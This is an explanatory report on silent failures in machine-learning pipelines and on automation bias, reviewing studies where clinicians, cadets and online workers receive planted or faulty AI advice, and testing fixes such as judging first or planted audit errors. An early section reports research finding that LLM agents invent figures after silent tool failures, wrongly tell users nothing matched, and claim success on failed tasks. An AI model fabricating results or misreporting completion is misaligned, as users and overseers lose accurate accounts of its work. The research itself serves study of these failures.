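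An agent is a language model that works in several steps and calls other programs, known as tools, to get information or take actions. The tools are often APIs with silent failures of their own. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial service that searches for people by job and company size. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people, but the same search with "vice_president" found none. When the researchers wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the range, reported success and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size range.

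Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 vendors and found that the way a service stated a rule made a large difference to whether it reported an error. When a machine-readable specification set out the rule, all 111 cases produced a proper error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of the documentation, 44 of 61 cases failed silently. The researchers work for Monid, whose platform carried the requests, and they tested only services available through it. But *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports similar behaviour in public research databases. Eleven of 15 had at least one silent fault, and a misnamed filter could inflate a count by up to 691 times.

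Agents seldom compensated for these faults. In Li and colleagues' full tasks, the language models detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they wrongly told the user that nothing matched, and in another 12% they invented a figure. Dip and colleagues built a test catalogue with known answers and silent faults. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs, and three newer commercial models did so in 70.2%. Warnings had little effect. A second model that saw the results of consistency checks flagged most of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged.

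An explicit error is much easier for an agent to handle than a failure the tool doesn't report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value their tools had not returned, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether the tool's reply signalled the failure explained almost all of the variation. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data when it first received it.

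The report of an action can also be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the actual state of simulated personal apps. Among agent designs that explicitly announce completion, the agent claimed success in 75.8% of failures. In an operational system, a case could be marked "address updated" when nobody has changed the address, and the next reviewer would have no reason to open the case.

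### When actions change the data

Acting on recommendations changes the outcomes that the organisation later uses to judge or retrain the model. Suppose the lender offers every customer in the queue a payment plan, which cuts their risk of default from 60% to 30%. After retraining on the new outcomes, the model gives customers with three late payments a score of 0.30. They fall below the threshold, nobody calls them, and their default rate returns to 60%. The next retraining puts them back in the queue. Each version of the model fits its training data but leads to the wrong decision about whom to call.

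*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in hospitals. A model warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall within six hours, clinicians treat the patient, and the pressure doesn't fall. In the records, this looks like a false alarm. The more successful the treatment, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital might switch it off. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on such records can remove the signals that made the model useful.

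A feedback loop can also make a bad recommendation look right. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, which is invented, a hospital reserves a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without the machine and dies. After several years of such decisions, the records contain no survivors in this group, and the retrained model estimates a 0% chance. If the machine has improved by then, the records can't show it, because nobody in the group has used it. No step in this example requires an unusual mistake.

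van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a harmful model can keep its AUROC or even improve it. They imagine a clinic that gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates them better than before. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that had previously treated everyone or no one. It is enough to show that good accuracy after launch doesn't establish that a model is helping.

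In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after launch, meaning that its predicted rates match the observed rates. If patients with a predicted risk of 60% still have the bad outcome 60% of the time after doctors begin to act on the prediction, those actions have not helped them.

Gradual feedback loops are harder to notice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommendation system that started without bias and retrained on outcomes it had influenced. A positive decision raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and a negative decision lowered it by the same amount. After about 10,000 steps, the predictions differed from users' underlying interest by about 0.2, too high for one group and too low for the other. They would have looked accurate against the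 recorded outcomes, because the system's decisions had shifted those outcomes in the same direction.

Sculley and colleagues also describe hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. One system might choose the products on a web page and another the reviews, so improving one changes what people click in the other. *SPARRA* has a loop between versions of the same score. General practitioners could already see version 3 and may have acted on it, so the training data for version 4 could include patients who stayed out of hospital because of the earlier warning.

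Some cases never get a label, such as claims that an insurer pays without investigating. If the claims system records these as "no fraud", the next model trains on them as if someone had checked them and found no fraud. Using reviewers' decisions as labels causes a similar problem, because when a reviewer accepts a wrong score out of automation bias, that score becomes a label in the training data.

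Substitute labels can fill part of the gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's output. When they disagree, staff inspect the case. But the language model can misread a report, and if the radiologist saw the imaging model's output before writing the report, the extracted diagnosis and that output will agree more often than they should.

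## Experiments that give people wrong recommendations

When a pipeline fails silently, reviewers see wrong recommendations that look like all the others. Researchers can recreate this by giving people cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. They know which advice was wrong and who followed it, so they can count commission errors directly. A few experiments also count omission errors and rejections of correct advice.

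### How the experiments work

In the most thorough design, people judge the same cases twice, once alone and once with advice, with a gap of some weeks in which they should have forgotten the cases. The researchers compare each person's two answers to each case. In a simpler design, everyone gets advice on every case, and the researchers compare accuracy when the advice was right with accuracy when it was wrong. The errors in the advice can come from a real model, or the researchers can plant them and choose how frequent and plausible they are.

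*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the simpler design with 27 radiologists. They sorted breast X-rays into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

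The inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% in the moderately experienced group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the very experienced group. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more serious than it was. In a clinic, that mistake could bring a healthy woman back for more tests.

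These effects are very large, but they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped them. An answer also had to match the category exactly, so choosing an adjacent category counted as an error. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, grades results from simulated reading experiments as signals for further research, below findings from well-controlled trials.

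In a newer experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The researchers made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong by shifting them one category, which kept the errors plausible. When radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%).

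Both experiments measured what happens when the software displays a wrong answer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers that the product itself had missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

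The median reader found 71% of the missed cancers when reading alone but only 39% with the AI, a fall from about ten of the 14 to between five and six. The additional misses are omission errors. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, which fits the idea that they searched less. This change is small, though, and may not explain the whole fall in detection.

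On the cancer-free mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI, although it had put three marks on the image. Perhaps the readers found the marks easy to dismiss and took the lack of a mark elsewhere as reassurance. Or they may have become more reluctant to report anything by the second round, which would have lowered detection and raised the share of correct clearances. The design can't rule this out because every reader used the AI second.

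### Errors per case and errors per wrong recommendation

An experiment's headline figure depends heavily on the denominator the researchers choose. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real model's estimates. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test.

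In 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert moved to the model's side of the 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct answer in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which they note is close to the 6–11% that earlier studies found in other medical specialties. But the 560 include judgments where the model was on the right side of the threshold and this error could not happen, so the rate per wrong prediction must be higher.

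The experts' estimates nevertheless became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Most changes to an estimate don't cross the 25% line, so the model could improve the estimates overall and still cause more wrong decisions than it corrected.

For numerical estimates, researchers can also measure how far people move towards the advice:

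weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 30% has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, this compromise looks reasonable but produces a wrong decision. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that ignores the direction of the change, and found an average of 0.51. That may overstate the model's influence, because an expert who ignored the model's 40% but moved from 20% to 15% would still score 0.17. Some of the 38 reversals could also be ordinary inconsistency, since people often give different estimates when they see the same image twice. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many were.

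In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without a model called PulmoFoundation, at least four weeks apart and in random order. This produced 5,264 pairs of readings. The pathologists were right in 91.7% of readings with the model and 83.2% without it. The model showed them a wrong prediction in only 120 of the 5,264 readings with the model, or 2.3%.

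In 93 of those 120 readings, the pathologist's final answer matched the model's wrong prediction. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the model but gave its wrong answer when using it. The pathologist did not adopt the wrong prediction in the remaining 27 of the 120 readings, and 26 of those answers were correct. At most 39 readings (12 plus 27) could therefore have been right without the model.

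| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost, per reading | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Correct answers lost, per wrong prediction | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Correct answers lost, per wrong prediction on a case the pathologist got right alone | 12 of at most 39 | At least 31% |
| Final answers that match a wrong prediction | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

To judge how much harm the model did in this trial, a hospital should compare the first figure with the 477 readings in which a wrong answer became right. The 77.5% is a poor measure of automation bias because it mostly reflects cases that were hard for both the model and the pathologists.

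A low rate of harm per case, measured while a model works well, is a poor guide to the harm when the model fails silently, because wrong predictions can become much more common. Suppose a broken data feed makes 200 of every 1,000 predictions wrong, and the errors fall on ordinary cases. Pathologists who are right 83% of the time would get about 166 of those 200 cases right alone. If they gave up correct answers at the 31% rate, they would lose about 51 in every 1,000 readings, compared with about two in the trial. This estimate is only illustrative, since pathologists may resist a wrong prediction better when the case is easy.

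### Faulty advice from language models

Language models can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make it more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the unmodified recommendations, while the other saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

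Assessors scored the diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unmodified advice and 73.3% in the group given advice with planted errors. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, including three for which both groups had the same unmodified advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the gap in first-choice accuracy in those cases would be about 29 percentage points, compared with 14 across all six. The effect on physicians who read the faulty advice may have been larger still, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

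The trial had no group without AI, so it can't distinguish between two explanations for the faulty-advice group's lower scores. The errors may have misled the physicians, which would be automation bias. Or the physicians may have scored lower because they had to solve three cases without the good advice that the other group received, which would only mean that good advice helps. The trial does show that the quality of the advice still affected physicians who had taken a short course.

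In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) used an online panel to recruit 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 diagnoses and recommendations that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. After each decision, the participant learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost points.

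Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, 374 of 748, although they could see from the feedback that errors were common. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones. An employer who asks staff whether they trust a system may therefore learn little about whether they will reject its errors. Accepting could have been easier because most participants were nurses, who don't usually make the diagnosis, or because none of them had to work out an answer themselves.

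### Rejecting correct recommendations

A reviewer can avoid rejecting good advice by accepting everything, or avoid commission errors by rejecting everything, without checking any of it. Researchers therefore need the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong recommendations to see whether people can tell them apart. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so they could partly distinguish them. They rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations (16.5%), but that figure may be too high because the researchers counted 50 missing answers, across all recommendations, as rejections.

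An experiment with future army officers appears to show the opposite balance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. They then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

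The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. But the advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so nobody could make this error in them. For the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 18.2% and 8.3%. Both are probably still too low, because participants whose first answer already matched the wrong advice could not switch to it.

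Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure is much weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it looks, because the researchers counted every case in which a participant received correct advice and did not switch. This seems to include people who had already given the right answer. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 one would expect from 702 participants with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so the researchers do not appear to have removed the rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed.

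The experiment therefore doesn't establish that rejecting good advice was more common than accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The evidence for a difference between cadets and the public is stronger, but the cause is uncertain. Cadets changed their answers less often in general. They had also done better in practice rounds, getting 77% correct compared with the public's 52%, which is close to guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so military training is only one possible explanation.

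The PulmoFoundation trial offers clearer evidence that experts ignore good advice. Guo and colleagues' figures imply that pathologists gave a wrong answer in about 7% of the readings where the model showed them the correct one. Because the model was nearly always right, that 7% amounts to roughly 350 readings, while the final answer matched a wrong prediction in 93. When a model is accurate, reviewers can make more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, even if they accept most of the bad advice they see.

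People may also fail to benefit from a model without distrusting it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have rejected its answers, which would be algorithm aversion, but others may have asked it the wrong question or not used it much. The final scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

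### Why the results differ

The main results are hard to compare because the experiments differ in almost every respect, including what counts as an error.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20–46% correct with wrong suggestions, 80–82% with correct ones |
| Pesapane's team, in AuntMinnieEurope | 6 radiologists | At least 30% | Followed planted errors in 36% of cases when the AI came first |
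| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 47% | Found 39% of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 71% alone |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | About half of the images had substantial errors in cell detection | Wrongly overturned a correct answer in 7% of all judgments |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 pathologists | 2.3% | Lost a correct answer for 10% of wrong predictions |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 50% in one group | 76% of first-choice diagnoses correct, compared with 91% in the other group |
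| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | 52% | Accepted 50% of wrong recommendations |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | About 50% | Switched to wrong advice in an estimated 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of rounds that contained it |

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 experiments with AI systems for data analysis and found conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias, even among experiments with similar levels of automation. They attribute much of the conflict to vague task descriptions, artificial settings and too few tests with the people who would use the system.

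Experience usually reduces commission errors. Dratsch and colleagues found a steady improvement across their three groups, and Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years of practice moved less towards the model's estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading advice nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did as well as before. But the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had long experience and still missed many of the cancers that the AI missed. Expertise may help more when the AI gives a wrong answer that an expert can examine and dismiss than when it misses something the expert then has to find without help.

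The rate among the cadets was probably low partly because they could easily check the recommendations. They could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, so a wrong recommendation conflicted with something they could see. A pathologist who doubts a tumour percentage would have to count the cells, which takes too long for routine work.

Having people judge before they see the advice, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, can't by itself explain the differences between experiments. Kahn and colleagues' participants gave their own answer first and were then reminded of it, and relatively few switched. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who judged first changed a correct assessment to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, only slightly less than the 36.1% who followed it when it came first. The 36.1% may include radiologists who would have been wrong anyway, whereas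 the 33.9% counts only those who gave up a correct answer, so the benefit of judging first could be smaller than the difference suggests, or zero.

Most of these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a system that an organisation would normally keep using. This could make people more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the experiments understate how readily people follow a rare error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. However, suspicion grew slowly where researchers looked for it. Among Choudhury and colleagues' participants, trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases, and in only one of the two sets of cases.

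The type of error also matters. Experimenters can plant an error in any case, including an easy one, while a real model tends to make errors on cases that people also find difficult. Pesapane's one-category shifts were designed to be hard to notice. A broken data feed might produce subtle errors like these or absurd ones, such as a low risk score for a patient who is obviously very ill, and no single rate from these experiments can describe both.

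None of the participants' answers affected a patient or an aircraft. Real consequences might make people more careful, but the queues and interruptions of real work might make them less so. Rosbach and colleagues imitated time pressure with a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts overturned 19 correct answers in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance, and a countdown is a poor substitute for the pressure of real clinical work.

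### What changes over months of use

In most of these experiments, people worked with the advice for a few dozen cases. Even ten correct suggestions at the start of an experiment are probably too few to produce complacency. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had plenty of experience with mammograms but little experience using AI.

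This gap has a practical reason. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a researcher needs 600 cases to show each person 12 errors. At about 30 seconds a mammogram, a typical time in Taib and colleagues' experiment, each person would need five hours to read them. If 0.2% are wrong, each person would need 50 hours. Planting errors in 30% of the cases reduces the work to 40 cases and 20 minutes, but it also removes the long run of correct recommendations that might have made people stop checking.

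None of these experiments tested the situation most relevant to silent failure, in which a system works well for months and then gets worse without warning. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might overlook a change after an update to its software or to the mammography machine.

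Routine use could also make people better at spotting errors. Over a year, a radiologist might learn that the AI often marks harmless calcium deposits and start to disregard those marks, but only if she finds out when the AI was wrong. Choudhury and colleagues told their participants immediately, but a screening radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years, if at all.

Long use of AI may change how well people perform without it, which would alter the comparison these experiments depend on. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After doctors began using AI routinely, the share of unaided examinations in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients. But if doctors do lose skill, a later experiment could find that wrong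 advice makes little difference because they would miss the same growths without it.

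## Experiments on ways to improve human review

Employers can try to reduce automation bias by changing how people review recommendations, as well as by changing the model that produces them. Researchers have tested several changes to the review process, mostly on prepared cases where mistakes could not harm anyone. A good change makes reviewers reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. Rejecting slightly more of the many correct recommendations can cancel the benefit of catching far more of the few wrong ones.

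### Judging the case before seeing the recommendation

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgement and makes the person think. Medicine already used some, such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In its online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

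Researchers tested three "forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, on a task that involved choosing an ingredient. Participants either chose first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button when they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with these designs, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared immediately. They chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8%. People who had no AI chose the right one in 49%, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when people saw wrong suggestions.

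Across all the meals, people got 57% of ingredients right with forcing and 56% without it. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had erred in 5% of cases instead of 25%, the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and make people perform worse.

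In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing a recommendation drafted with GPT-4, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate error. When the advice was wrong, trainees who judged first matched the experts' answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the two groups scored about the same, at 65.2% and 66.2%.

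If those differences held elsewhere, judging first would improve accuracy wherever more than about 6% of recommendations were wrong. But that threshold is very uncertain, because Yan's confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points on good advice, which would raise the threshold above 40%.

Pesapane's radiologists in Milan gained little, if anything, from judging first, and some physicians may even do better when the AI goes first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases using GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven of them saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then read the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers. The system could also show both groups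 a comparison of the two analyses, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who assessed the case themselves first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. It also took slightly less time, 631 seconds a case compared with 688. The time difference was significant only when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the AI-second group.

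This result is compatible with Yan's. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided physicians, so its early influence should mostly help. The trial is much weaker evidence about a model that has silently failed, although it did record some harm. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

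### Explanations and stated uncertainty

An explanation could help a reviewer notice faulty reasoning, but only if the reviewer examines it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people will examine an explanation when it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough compared with working out the answer alone. They asked participants to identify which of a maze's four exits was correct, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so tracing it exposed the error.

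In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the highlighted route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in the largest mazes (50 squares wide). It made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, probably because people could solve those without much help. A second experiment gave the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". These were no better than no explanation, since following them took about as much effort as solving the maze.

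The mazes were a favourable test because the explanation always revealed the error, but a medical explanation can be wrong and still sound plausible. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with source citations or contained visible inconsistencies. A link to the relevant line of an invoice is therefore likely to help a claims handler more than a paragraph on why the claim seems genuine.

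Showing the model's uncertainty has done little to improve human review. One of Buçinca and colleagues' comparison designs showed the AI's confidence alongside its explanation whenever the AI was unsure, but participants did no better than with the explanation alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists uncertainty displays among the changes with no effect.

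*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes a test in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. In some versions, they were more confident after a poor decision.

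A silent failure is a further problem for uncertainty displays, because the model computes its confidence from the same faulty inputs as its recommendation. If a lender's lookup wrongly returns zero late payments, the confidence shown for that customer's low risk score can be as high as for any other customer's score.

### Making correction as easy as acceptance

Review software often lets people accept a recommendation with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers in the US. Each worker checked ten values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, though the researchers had prepared the values themselves. Workers could check each value against the original table and the rules on which figures counted, both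 shown on screen.

The researchers varied three conditions at random:

- Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Some workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them had wrong values and three had correct ones.

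Workers who had to supply the right value marked fewer values as wrong, because the extra work made them less willing to reject any. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but that small advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers. The paper's abstract focuses on the missed errors and omits the drop in wrongly rejected values.

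Making rejection easier could do more harm than good when errors are rare. Suppose a simpler form leads reviewers to catch five more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also to reject five more of every 100 correct ones. Among 1,000 recommendations with an error rate of 2%, they would catch one more error and wrongly reject 49 more recommendations. That might still be worthwhile if a missed error could injure a patient and a wrong rejection only wastes a minute. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a value creates no extra work for the person judging it.

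Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance, according to the abstract. They were measured for only 1,230 workers, fewer than half of the total, who answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, this doesn't show that employers could improve reviews by making staff more sceptical.

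Seeing three wrong or three correct values first had no clear effect on how carefully workers checked the other seven. Workers may have judged each table on its own, or three examples may be too few to change anyone's opinion of a system.

### Accountability, training and planted errors

Making reviewers accountable should lead to more checking if it makes them care more about errors, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that accountability made no significant difference to pilots in simulated flights. Bonuses are another way to make errors matter to reviewers. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger bonuses reduced reliance on wrong answers in maze tasks, but the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no meaningful effect. An average worker had a one-in-ten chance of £0.75, so that bonus was worth only about 7.5 pence. Some workers may also have been trying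 hard already, and a bonus could not help those who had misunderstood a rule.

The evidence on training is also hard to interpret. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT-4o had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial could not show whether the course helped. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise on simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI advice and pause when a recommendation conflicts with what they see at the bedside. Such practice seems sensible, but it might also teach people to distrust good advice. According to Buçinca and colleagues, earlier studies of medical diagnosis found that a forcing step at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias.

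An employer can also plant known errors among real recommendations and count how many a reviewer catches. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Beck and colleagues propose planting errors throughout a review task in future experiments, to see whether people notice them. The software must be able to cancel a planted error that a reviewer accepts, or the test could cause a wrong payment or treatment.

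One day's results give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. Suppose a reviewer handles 400 recommendations a day, eight of which are planted errors, and catches five of the eight. Her true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 85%. After 20 working days and 160 planted errors, the estimate would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. If reading a recommendation takes 20 seconds and checking it takes another two minutes, the eight planted errors would take up to 19 minutes of her day.

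The result also depends on which errors the employer plants. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of the values with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the values that broke a rule about which figures to count. An employer who planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how well reviewers catch errors of judgement.

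Planted errors can also change how much reviewers check. In the checking model, a check costs the reviewer $2 but is worth only $0.60 at an error rate of 0.2%, so the reviewer has no reason to check. Planting errors in another 2% of cases raises the value of a check to $6.60, if missing a planted error costs the reviewer as much as missing a real one. The reviewer would then check everything, which would limit the damage from a silent failure. But while the machine-learning model works normally, those checks cost the employer more than the losses they prevent.

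| Practice | Cost in time | Effect on use of correct recommendations | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | An initial judgement on every case | Probably a small loss, though the estimates are uncertain | Online tasks, written cases and prepared mammograms |
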